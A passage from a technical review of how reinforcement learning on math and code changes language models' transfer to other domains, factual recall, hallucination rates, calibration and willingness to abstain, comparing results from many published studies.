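Transfer can fail even between two math tasks. Li and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 10,000 problems from DeepScaleR, a collection of math questions, and its MATH500 score rose from 56.4 to 76.0. They also tested it on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number exactly once. Its CountDown score fell from 1.05 to 0.04. They found that the base model often broke the rule about using each number once. The same training raised the instruct model's CountDown score from 24.4 to 35.3, so the math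 was probably a smaller obstacle than following the rule.

Even on the task it was trained on, a model may score higher without having learned a better method. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) studied scheduling activities and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list, two problems that each have a single best solution. RLVR raised the scores, but often by strengthening superficial heuristics. A model that has learned such shortcuts has learned little that it can use on other problems.

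### Starting from a model that already reasons

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Cheng and colleagues. They first compared 18 published models with the models those had been trained from, on 16 benchmarks covering math, code and "knowledge-intensive" reasoning about medicine, law, finance and facts in tables. In-domain accuracy rose by 2.9 points on average, and out-of-domain accuracy fell by 3.2.

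The changes behind that second average ranged from −27.9 to +24.3 points, and 12 of the 18 models lost accuracy out of domain. Some of the largest changes look like the result of formatting failures. In TabFact, a model judges whether a table supports a statement, so guessing should score about 50%. Skywork-o1, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on math and code, scored 7.1% on it, down from 64.2%, while a 14-billion-parameter coding model rose from 4.3% to 64.7%.

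The team's own training runs are easier to interpret. The team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for one pass through 40,000 problems, separately for math, code and knowledge-intensive questions. Math training raised math accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered accuracy on everything else by 1.8 points.

Nearly all of that out-of-domain loss comes from two tests. After math training, the model's score fell by 7.3 points on FinBench, a finance benchmark, and by 2.8 on MedQA, a medical one. The other three knowledge benchmarks changed by +2.0, +1.0 and −0.1, and the model improved on six of the seven coding benchmarks.

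Hu and colleagues also followed a math run for two passes through the data:

| Training steps | Change in math | Change outside math |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.74 | −0.31 |
| 300 | +3.19 | −0.63 |
| 600 | +4.53 | −0.92 |
| 900 | +4.91 | −1.11 |
| 1,200 | +4.72 | −1.47 |

They attribute the widening gap to overfitting, in which the model adapts too closely to its training problems. Neither change at 100 steps is statistically significant, but the later losses are significant and grow fairly steadily.

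The comparison with the starting model seems less reliable. At the four checkpoints with full results, the model scored about 73 on MATH500, compared with 84.2 before training and 87.1 in the team's original math run. The same checkpoints beat the original run on the other three math benchmarks. Math training is unlikely to cut one math score by 11 points while raising three others, so the scoring may have changed between the two sets of tests. Such a change wouldn't affect the trend across checkpoints.

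The starting model probably explains much of the disagreement with more favorable studies. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned this model on reasoning solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. A base model can easily learn to reason at length and to finish with a readable answer, which helps on almost any test. A model that has already learned these things has mostly narrower things left to learn from math.

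One of Hu and colleagues' checks fits this explanation. They repeated the math training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an ordinary instruct model, and it gained 6.5 points in math and an average of 1.4 points on tasks outside math. They treat this as the same failure to generalize because the gap between the two gains is again about 5 points. But a gap of that size can occur with either a small gain or a small loss outside math, and the difference matters to anyone using the model. The 1.4-point average also combines very different changes, including a rise of 33 points on MedQA and a fall of 17 on MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks.

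Hu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how similar the domains are. They had one language model solve 1,470 benchmark tasks and another label each step of its reasoning as planning, calculation, checking and so on. They compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. The divergence was 0.18 between math and code, 0.29 between math and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks.

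This would explain why math training helped with code. But the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain their other main finding, that training on knowledge-intensive questions improved math while math training did not improve knowledge-intensive reasoning.

### Code training from two starting points

Code training gives the clearest example of how the starting model affects the result. Li and colleagues trained both the base and the instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B on the same 12,000 programming problems:

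| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.4 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| CountDown | 1.1 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 |
| Knights and knaves | 17.9 | 13.9 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| ZebraLogicBench | 0.3 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 32.1 |

The base model got worse on every test except the Zebra puzzles, and the instruct model got better on every test except CountDown. The AIME changes are only one problem each and can be ignored. After reading the outputs, Li and colleagues concluded that code training had made the format of the base model's answers rigid and inconsistent, so the scoring program could not find the answers to non-code questions. The instruct model had already learned to answer in different forms and seems to have kept that flexibility.

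Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that code training raised the same base model's math scores by 5.9 points. They used different code problems, a different prompt and their own rule for choosing a checkpoint, any of which could explain the reversal. An evaluator should therefore test a model with more than one prompt template before concluding that code training did or did not harm its reasoning.

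### Bringing out old abilities or learning new ones

In several of these experiments, math improves after almost any training. Training on science problems raised GURU's math scores by 16.5 points, nearly as much as training on math problems did. Yang and colleagues found gains of 18 to 26 points on MATH500 from each of their four training domains, including puzzles. *Reasoning Gym* (2025), which introduces a library of automatically generated tasks, reports a 21.8% improvement in algebra after training on games.

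Cheng and colleagues hypothesize that the base model saw a great deal of math in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning of almost any kind elicits what it already knows. On this view, logic and simulation improve only with their own training data because the model has to learn a new skill. They prefer this explanation to the possibility that games teach something algebra also needs. Yang and colleagues also propose much the same hypothesis, but neither team measured how much of each domain the pretraining data contained.

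Other evidence for elicitation comes from training that could hardly have taught any math. Cheng and colleagues cite studies that raised math scores by giving random rewards, rewarding wrong answers, or training on a single example. These effects were often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other model families. Nearly all the experiments in this section used Qwen models, so the large gains in math from unrelated training may not occur in other models.

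Researchers try to separate elicitation from learning with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When k is large, pass@k can be high even for a problem the model rarely solves, so it indicates what the model can solve at all rather than what it usually solves.

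Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 5% of the time. After training, the model solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt and much worse with 64. In this example, training made one existing solution reliable, but the model lost the other. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal and concluded that current training makes models find solutions more efficiently without giving them new ones.

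Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with their GURU models and got results that varied by task. On AIME, the base model caught up with GURU-7B at 64 samples, as Yue and colleagues' account predicts, but the 32B base model never caught up with GURU-32B. On Zebra puzzles, both GURU models stayed ahead of their base models, and GURU-32B was still improving at the largest number of samples. They also cite work in which a model trained for much longer found solutions that its base model missed even with extensive sampling, especially in domains where the base model was weak.

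The Zebra result is less convincing than it looks because a base model that almost never gives a readable answer will have a low pass@k even if its reasoning is sometimes right. Li and colleagues' results suggest that unreadable answers are common on these puzzles. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings. Cheng and colleagues found that more random sampling raised the trained model's pass@k at large k, recovering some of the variety that training had removed. They recommend interpreting pass@k cautiously.

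On knights-and-knaves puzzles, the jump from about 20% to over 90% is harder to explain by format alone, because other training would also have fixed the format but left scores near 30%. However, the jump only shows learning within the training domain. In Li and colleagues' results, transfer to other domains was uneven, as their puzzle-trained base model gained 12 points on MATH500 but lost 13 on MBPP.

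### The order of training

Developers often train on one domain after another, so later training can undo earlier gains. Yang and colleagues tested this with 5,000 problems from each of four domains. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA, a science test. When math training followed, the score fell by 12.9 points to 25.4%. With math first and science second, the model scored 40.8%, though the 2.5-point gain over science alone may well be noise. The order also affected math scores, which were 83.3% with math first and 77.8% with science first.

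The 12.9-point drop may have happened because the model forgot some science, or because later training on math taught it to stop choosing a letter on multiple-choice questions. The second would lower its score without removing any knowledge. GPQA is a multiple-choice test with four options, so 25.4% is about what guessing would give, and the base model scored only about 10% at the start of training. The science training data was also multiple choice. Yang and colleagues did not test the second explanation, and they say they have no detailed explanation for the order effects.

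Not every pair of domains interfered like this. Training on logic or other puzzles after science lowered GPQA scores by less than a point. Logic scores fell by 5.1 points when science training came after logic training and by 7.6 when it came before. With three domains, the best order (logic, math, science) averaged 70.0% and the worst (science, math, logic) averaged 56.3%, even though both used the same problems.

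### Mixing domains as a repair

Mixing the domains in a single run avoids most of this. Yang and colleagues' mixed run on math, science and logic averaged 71.9%, higher than any of the six orders. It also scored higher than the single-domain specialists on science (40.0 against 38.3) and logic (95.4 against 88.1), but 2.3 points lower than the math specialist on math.

Cheng and colleagues' mixed run also outscored the specialists in math, code and science, and was at most 1.7 points behind in the other three domains. Li and colleagues found that training on math and puzzles together cut the base model's average code score from 67.5 to 44.9. Adding code problems raised the score to about 73.6, calculated from their published averages.

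Mixing domains can also lower scores, however. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the average puzzle score was 62.0 after training on puzzles alone and 49.7 after training on all three domains. GURU-32B scored 34.9 on AIME 2024, while Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model, trained from the same base, scored 47.5. Those two models differ in more than the mixture, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

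The favorable results also depend on whether the researchers fixed the amount of data per domain or in total. Cheng and colleagues trained each specialist on 3,000 problems and the mixed model on 3,000 from each of the six domains, so the mixed model had six times as much data. Yang and colleagues also fixed the amount per domain. Hu and colleagues instead fixed the total at 40,000 problems, which left about 13,300 per domain. Their mixed model gained 1.9 points on code but lost 2.2 on knowledge-intensive tasks and 3.6 on math. Most of the math loss comes from the same suspicious MATH500 scores as before, but the smaller share of math problems could also have contributed.

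They report that mixing improved accuracy by 2.7 points overall relative to the "best" single-domain model, but the comparison uses the worst single-domain results. For math, it lists −0.15, although their math-trained model had gained 3.1. The experiment therefore shows that mixing can avoid the worst outcomes of narrow training, but it gives little evidence about whether mixing can match a specialist given the same amount of data.

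## Checking factual recall

Training on math and code gives a model little practice at recalling facts, such as a scientist's birthplace. It may even make the model worse at recalling them, either by overwriting facts stored in the parameters or by changing how the model answers. Researchers test for this with closed-book questions, which a model has to answer without documents or web search.

### Correct, wrong and declined answers

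OpenAI's SimpleQA test has 4,326 short questions selected to be hard for GPT-4. A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Matching the text of the response against the listed answer would take less computation but be less reliable. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, where the listed answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei. An exact-match program would mark "Brunei" wrong.

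Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly, out of either all questions or only those it attempted. Both can rise together, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| After training | 50 | 45 | 5 | 47% |

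After training, the model attempts 35 questions that it used to decline and gets 10 right and 25 wrong. Its accuracy rises by 10 points, and its false answers more than double. Guessing more often is enough to produce both changes, so the model may not have gained or lost any facts.

Something similar may have happened with OpenAI's reasoning models. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported these results on PersonQA, its own set of questions about public figures:

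| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

According to OpenAI, o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct ones and more false ones. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to 37% of them, compared with 8% for o3. The smaller o4-mini did worse than o1 on both measures, which guessing alone can't explain. OpenAI did not publish scores for these models from before their reasoning training, so the figures don't show the effect of that training.

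### Gains after some kinds of training and losses after others

Yao and colleagues compared released reasoning models with related models that don't reason at length. They sorted the reasoning models by whether developers had used SFT, reinforcement learning or both. These are some of their accuracy scores, with the comparison model's score first:

| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
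|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then RL | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT, then RL | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT, then RL | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| RL only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
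| SFT only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

They conclude that the full sequence makes models hallucinate less, while either method alone makes them hallucinate more. But they report only accuracy, so a lower score could mean more false answers, more declined questions or more responses that never reached an answer.

Yao and colleagues also trained no models themselves, and some of the pairs they compared do not show the same model before and after training. For Qwen3-32B, both scores come from one set of parameters, with thinking switched off and on. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with the instruct version of DeepSeek-V3, although R1 was trained from the base version. Developers of full-sequence models tend to train on much broader data, as DeepSeek did with R1, whereas the RL-only models were trained mainly on math and similar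 problems. The broader data could explain the better recall just as well as the combination of SFT and reinforcement learning.

The large TriviaQA losses are hard to dismiss as noise, but they may not reflect lost knowledge. DeepMath-Zero's TriviaQA score fell by 20 points, or 37%. A proportional drop on SimpleQA would have taken it from 5.3 to about 3.3, but its score there rose slightly. Yao and colleagues found that 14.7% of its wrong TriviaQA responses repeated the same flawed thought, sometimes until the model ran out of space, and that in another 4.3% the final answer contradicted the chain of thought. Together these failures affected about 12% of all the questions, so they could explain at most about 12 of the 20 lost points, and only if the model would otherwise have answered every one of those questions correctly.

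How much the parameters changed doesn't explain the losses either. GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters changed nearly 300 times as much on average as DeepMath-Zero's, yet GLM's recall improved. DeepMath-Zero's changes seem too small for training to have overwritten a third of its facts, although small changes to important parameters can do a lot of damage.

### A different result from different tests

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that reinforcement learning rewarded only by the final answer increases hallucination. They also began with released models, but used other tests. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and HalluQA does much the same in Chinese. In HaluEval-QA, the model sees two answers to a question and picks the correct one. Higher scores are better on all three:

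| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

The distilled models had the largest losses, but DeepSeek trained them by SFT on R1's solutions, so those losses are not evidence about reinforcement learning. The 11.6% on HaluEval-QA is far below chance, so it probably reflects unreadable answers, like the low HaluEval scores discussed earlier. Li and Ng did not pair GPT-4o with o1 in their main comparison, but their scores for those two models show the opposite pattern.

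Both studies compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. R1 recalled more facts than V3 in Yao and colleagues' tests but did worse in Li and Ng's. Both results can be right, because Li and Ng tested whether models reject popular misconceptions and how they judge two supplied answers, which are different tasks from recalling an obscure fact. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the choice of tests, though the survey by Hu and colleagues treats the two papers as evidence on opposite sides of an open debate.

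### Three proposed causes

Li and Ng offer a three-part mathematical explanation. It starts from a simple form of reinforcement learning where a wrong answer produces no update. When the model's probability p of being right is small, most updates are zero and a few are large. The update's variance is proportional to p(1 − p), and its standard deviation divided by its average size is √((1 − p)/p). That ratio is 1 when p is 0.5 and about 10 when p is 0.01, so training on very hard questions is noisy.

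Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible answers. To find a rare correct answer, the model needs enough entropy to keep trying different ones, and Li and Ng argue that this exploration raises the risk of hallucination.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer is stuck in what is called a spurious local optimum. It never earns a reward, so nothing in the training pushes it towards the right answer. GRPO has the same weakness when every answer in a group is wrong.

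This argument better explains why reinforcement learning might fail to correct a false answer than why a model would start giving new false answers. A model stuck on a wrong answer may have been stuck before training. The entropy argument is also hard to reconcile with studies in Hu and colleagues' survey, which find that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy sharply. Finally, all three mechanisms concern questions that the model practices on, so they don't by themselves explain how failed attempts at algebra would lead to a wrong answer about a treaty.

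Li and Ng's proposed remedy is to reward factual accuracy within the chain of thought. A checking model compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia. The algorithm then reinforces supported sentences and penalizes contradicted ones, whether or not the final answer is correct. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base this way on 8,000 math problems and 2,000 factual questions. Its score rose from 35.7 to 75.5 on MATH-500, from 38.2 to 58.4 on TruthfulQA and from 48.0 to 83.0 on HaluEval-QA.

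Ordinary GRPO on the same mixture did worse on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. This controlled comparison of two rewards supports checking the reasoning as well as the answer. It doesn't show that training on math alone would have increased hallucination, because both runs included factual questions.

### Rewarding recall directly

Reinforcement learning can improve recall when developers train for it. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three instruct models on factual questions, telling them to answer without a chain of thought. They used GRPO and rewarded any answer that a judge model accepted as correct. They also removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training set, so the models could not raise their scores by memorizing those facts. Accuracy changed as follows:

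| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

SFT on the same data helped much less. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, it raised Qwen's score only to 23.7 and slightly lowered Llama's.

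To see where the gains came from, the team sampled 128 answers to each question from the original models, then looked at the questions where those models' single most likely answer was wrong. Training fixed about 52% of these errors on Natural Questions when 9 to 16 of the 128 samples were correct. It still fixed 6% to 13% when none were correct. The trained models did about as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the original models did nearly as well as the trained ones. Training had mostly made correct answers more likely rather than adding facts.

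Yang and colleagues found that the hardest questions were the most useful for training. They trained separate models on equal amounts of easy, intermediate and very hard questions. The very hard ones, with no correct answer in 128 samples, made up 18% of the full training data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full set. Intermediate questions produced 70% and easy ones 31%.

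This is possible because a model can fail all 128 attempts and still have some chance of answering correctly. A model that answers correctly once in 200 attempts on average has about a 53% chance of getting none right in 128 (0.995 to the power of 128). When a correct answer turns up in training, GRPO reinforces it strongly. Li and Ng see these rare, large updates as a source of instability, but here they drove most of the improvement. GRPO still needs some correct answers to reinforce, which may be why SimpleQA scores hardly moved.

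One weakness is that Yang and colleagues counted only correct answers. Their reward does not encourage a model to decline questions, so some of the gain may come from attempting ones it used to decline, and false answers could have increased too.

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasoned before answering. They trained it by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA and let it keep its chain of thought. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA rose from 36.5 to 63.6. Its score on a more lenient measure, which extracts the answer from the response, rose from 60.1 to 70.0, so much of the 27-point exact-match gain came from better formatting. The lenient score also rose from 30.7 to 34.9 on Natural Questions, but only from 3.5 to 4.1 on SimpleQA, a change that was not statistically significant.

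### What a chain of thought can recover

Reasoning can help even with questions that only require recalling a fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, without changing their parameters. With up to 100 attempts per question, all three models found more correct answers with thinking on. Qwen3-32B's pass@k on a corrected subset of SimpleQA nearly doubled at some values of k.

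Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model's accuracy on the SimpleQA subset was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% with thinking off. The content of the chain of thought also helped. They extracted related facts from the original, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k.

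A model that recalls related facts this way can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a search-enabled model and found that chains of thought containing false ones were substantially more likely to end in a false answer. Li and Ng read 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and similarly found that most of R1's errors came from incorrect steps in its reasoning.

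Thinking before answering can also hide a loss of factual recall. Before Ma and Hewitt's training, GPT-OSS-20B scored 60.1 on TriviaQA with thinking and 45.2 without it. A gain of that size could hide a good deal of forgetting if an evaluator compares an instruct model that answers directly with a reasoning model that thinks first. Testing both models without thinking, then both with it, is safer.

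### Telling erased facts from unreachable ones

A model that answers a direct question wrongly may still have the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test that helps show whether it does. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One way to test whether a model has stored a fact is to give it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and ask it to continue. A second version puts a direct question at the end of the same passage, because models trained to answer requests don't always continue text well. The fact counts as stored if the model is usually right on either version, without thinking. The recall test leaves out the passage and consists of four questions, two in each direction. For example, one question is where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse is which band played its first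 gig at the Boardwalk club. The model passes if it is usually right on all four.

By this standard, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34% of them. With thinking, that share fell to 11% or 12%. Across the models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of facts that were stored but not directly recalled, and a much smaller share of those that were not stored.

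The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model needs to pass only one of the two storage tests but all four recall tests. If it passed each test 90% of the time, independently, it would appear to have stored 99% of facts and to recall only 66%. But the definitions don't explain the whole pattern. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of rare facts and 99.5% of popular ones, but it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

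Calderon and colleagues tested finished models, but an evaluator could run the same test on checkpoints from before and after training on math. The results would point to different causes:

| Change after training | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores fall both with and without the passage | The model lost stored facts |
| Scores hold with the passage but fall without it | The facts became harder to reach |
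| Declined answers fall and wrong answers rise | The model guesses more often |
| More responses loop or end without an answer | The model fails to finish its answers |

Pass@k is a check that takes less work. If the original model gives the right answer in 1 of 2 attempts and the trained model in 1 of 50, the fact is still in the trained model. A complete failure is less informative, since Yang and colleagues recovered some facts that had not appeared in 128 samples. With a very large number of attempts, a model can also guess some answers correctly by chance, such as a year.

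Reinforcement learning on math probably makes facts harder to recall more often than it erases them. The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies ran the storage test before and after such training. The claim is less well supported for SFT, which tends to move a model further from its starting point, and for obscure facts that the original model almost never produced.

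## Checking calibration and the willingness to abstain

A model can reduce the harm from its mistakes by stating a confidence that matches how often it is right (calibration) or by declining to answer (abstention). Reinforcement learning on math can damage both. Some of the damage also appears on math problems, so poor transfer explains only part of it.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states its confidence each time. These figures are invented:

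| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Hit rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0.30 |
| 60% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each row. Here it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.18.

The Brier score is calculated for each answer as the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), then averaged over all answers. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a correct one scores 0.01. This model's Brier score is 0.275. Lower is better for both measures.

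A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. If the model gave its overall accuracy, 49%, as its confidence on every question, its ECE would be zero, but a user couldn't tell which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.65, compared with the 0.5 it would get by stating 49% every time, which is the same as chance.

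ECE also falls when accuracy rises and confidence stays the same. A model that always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of one minus its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy from 50% to 70%, its ECE drops from 0.5 to 0.3, even though its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Tests of abstention need to measure both how often the model declines unanswerable questions and how often it declines answerable ones, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on the first measure.

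### Why a right-or-wrong reward favors guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a problem correctly. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, answering gets 0.2 on average and abstaining gets 0. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being correct.

If a wrong answer instead loses 1 point, answering with a 20% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. With a penalty of c for errors, answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

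GRPO gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so training makes abstention less likely on problems where guessing sometimes works and never makes it more likely on the others. A model that learned to guess everywhere would give more correct answers and more false ones on factual tests, as OpenAI's o3 did.

### Unanswerable questions before and after training

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Their instructions told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They measured refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions:

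- UMWP, 600 math word problems labeled by people;
- SelfAware, 1,032 general questions, such as where all aliens are located;
- 246 competition problems that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a key condition.

Refusals fell substantially for all the models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. In one example, the altered problem no longer gave the starting point of a run of consecutive integers. A trained model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

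UMWP and the altered competition problems are both math, so this damage happened inside the training domain. Every training problem had an answer, and the reward never favored declining to answer.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary training with rates after this mixed training:

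| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | Altered competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

Most math scores fell by 5 points or less. The largest drops, of up to 10 points, were on a contest with only 40 problems.

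The right proportion of unanswerable problems depends on the model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 30% before it declined most of them. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of them, but its accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The reward explains this trade-off if a model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart. With 10% unanswerable, always declining earns 0.1 per problem, and answering earns 0.9 times the model's success rate on answerable problems, so answering earns more if that rate is above 11%. With 50% unanswerable, answering can't earn more than the 0.5 that always declining earns.

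Because math training also raised refusals on SelfAware, Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The evidence is incomplete. A model that had learned to decline every question outside math would also score close to 100% on SelfAware, and all five of their tests with answerable questions were math tests. Ruling out this explanation would require testing the models on ordinary factual questions they can answer.

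The training data also had errors. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's alterations and judged about 87% correct, so the reward was sometimes wrong. Answering "I don't know" to an answerable problem still earns no reward, so this training doesn't encourage a model to admit that it can't solve one.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for whether language models abstain when they should. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its findings as showing that models struggle to do so and that fine-tuning for reasoning often makes this worse. That fine-tuning can include supervised fine-tuning, so the result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than a controlled test before and after reinforcement learning would be.

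### Stated confidence in math and elsewhere

Three more teams measured calibration before and after ordinary RLVR on math, as a baseline for methods of their own: Wang, Luo and colleagues in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Lee and Lee in *RL-ARC* (2026), and Fan, Gao and colleagues in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026). Here are their results alongside those of Damani and colleagues:

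| Team and model | ECE in math | ECE elsewhere | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 47.8% → 52.5% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 43.5% → 47.6% |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 51.4% → 47.2% |
| Lee and Lee, R1-distilled Llama-8B | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 46.0% → 40.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 | 45.4% → 43.9% |
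| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.42 → 0.32 | 45.5% → 49.5% |

"Elsewhere" means code for Fan and colleagues. For the others it is mostly factual questions, reading and general reasoning.

Training improved calibration in math mostly by raising accuracy. When a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE plus its accuracy is roughly its average stated confidence. For Damani and colleagues' model in math, that sum was 0.39 + 0.56 = 0.95 before training and 0.26 + 0.73 = 0.99 after it. On other tasks, where calibration got worse, the sum rose from about 0.93 to about 1. After training, the model's average stated confidence was close to 1 both in math and on the other tasks, but its accuracy moved much closer to that level only in math.

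After training, the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, even in math, which it had been trained on. The AUROC was 0.47 in math and 0.52 elsewhere.

Damani and colleagues also trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Expected calibration error (ECE) on other tasks rose from 0.40 to 0.46, a slightly larger increase than after math training. The right-or-wrong reward seems to worsen calibration whatever the subject.

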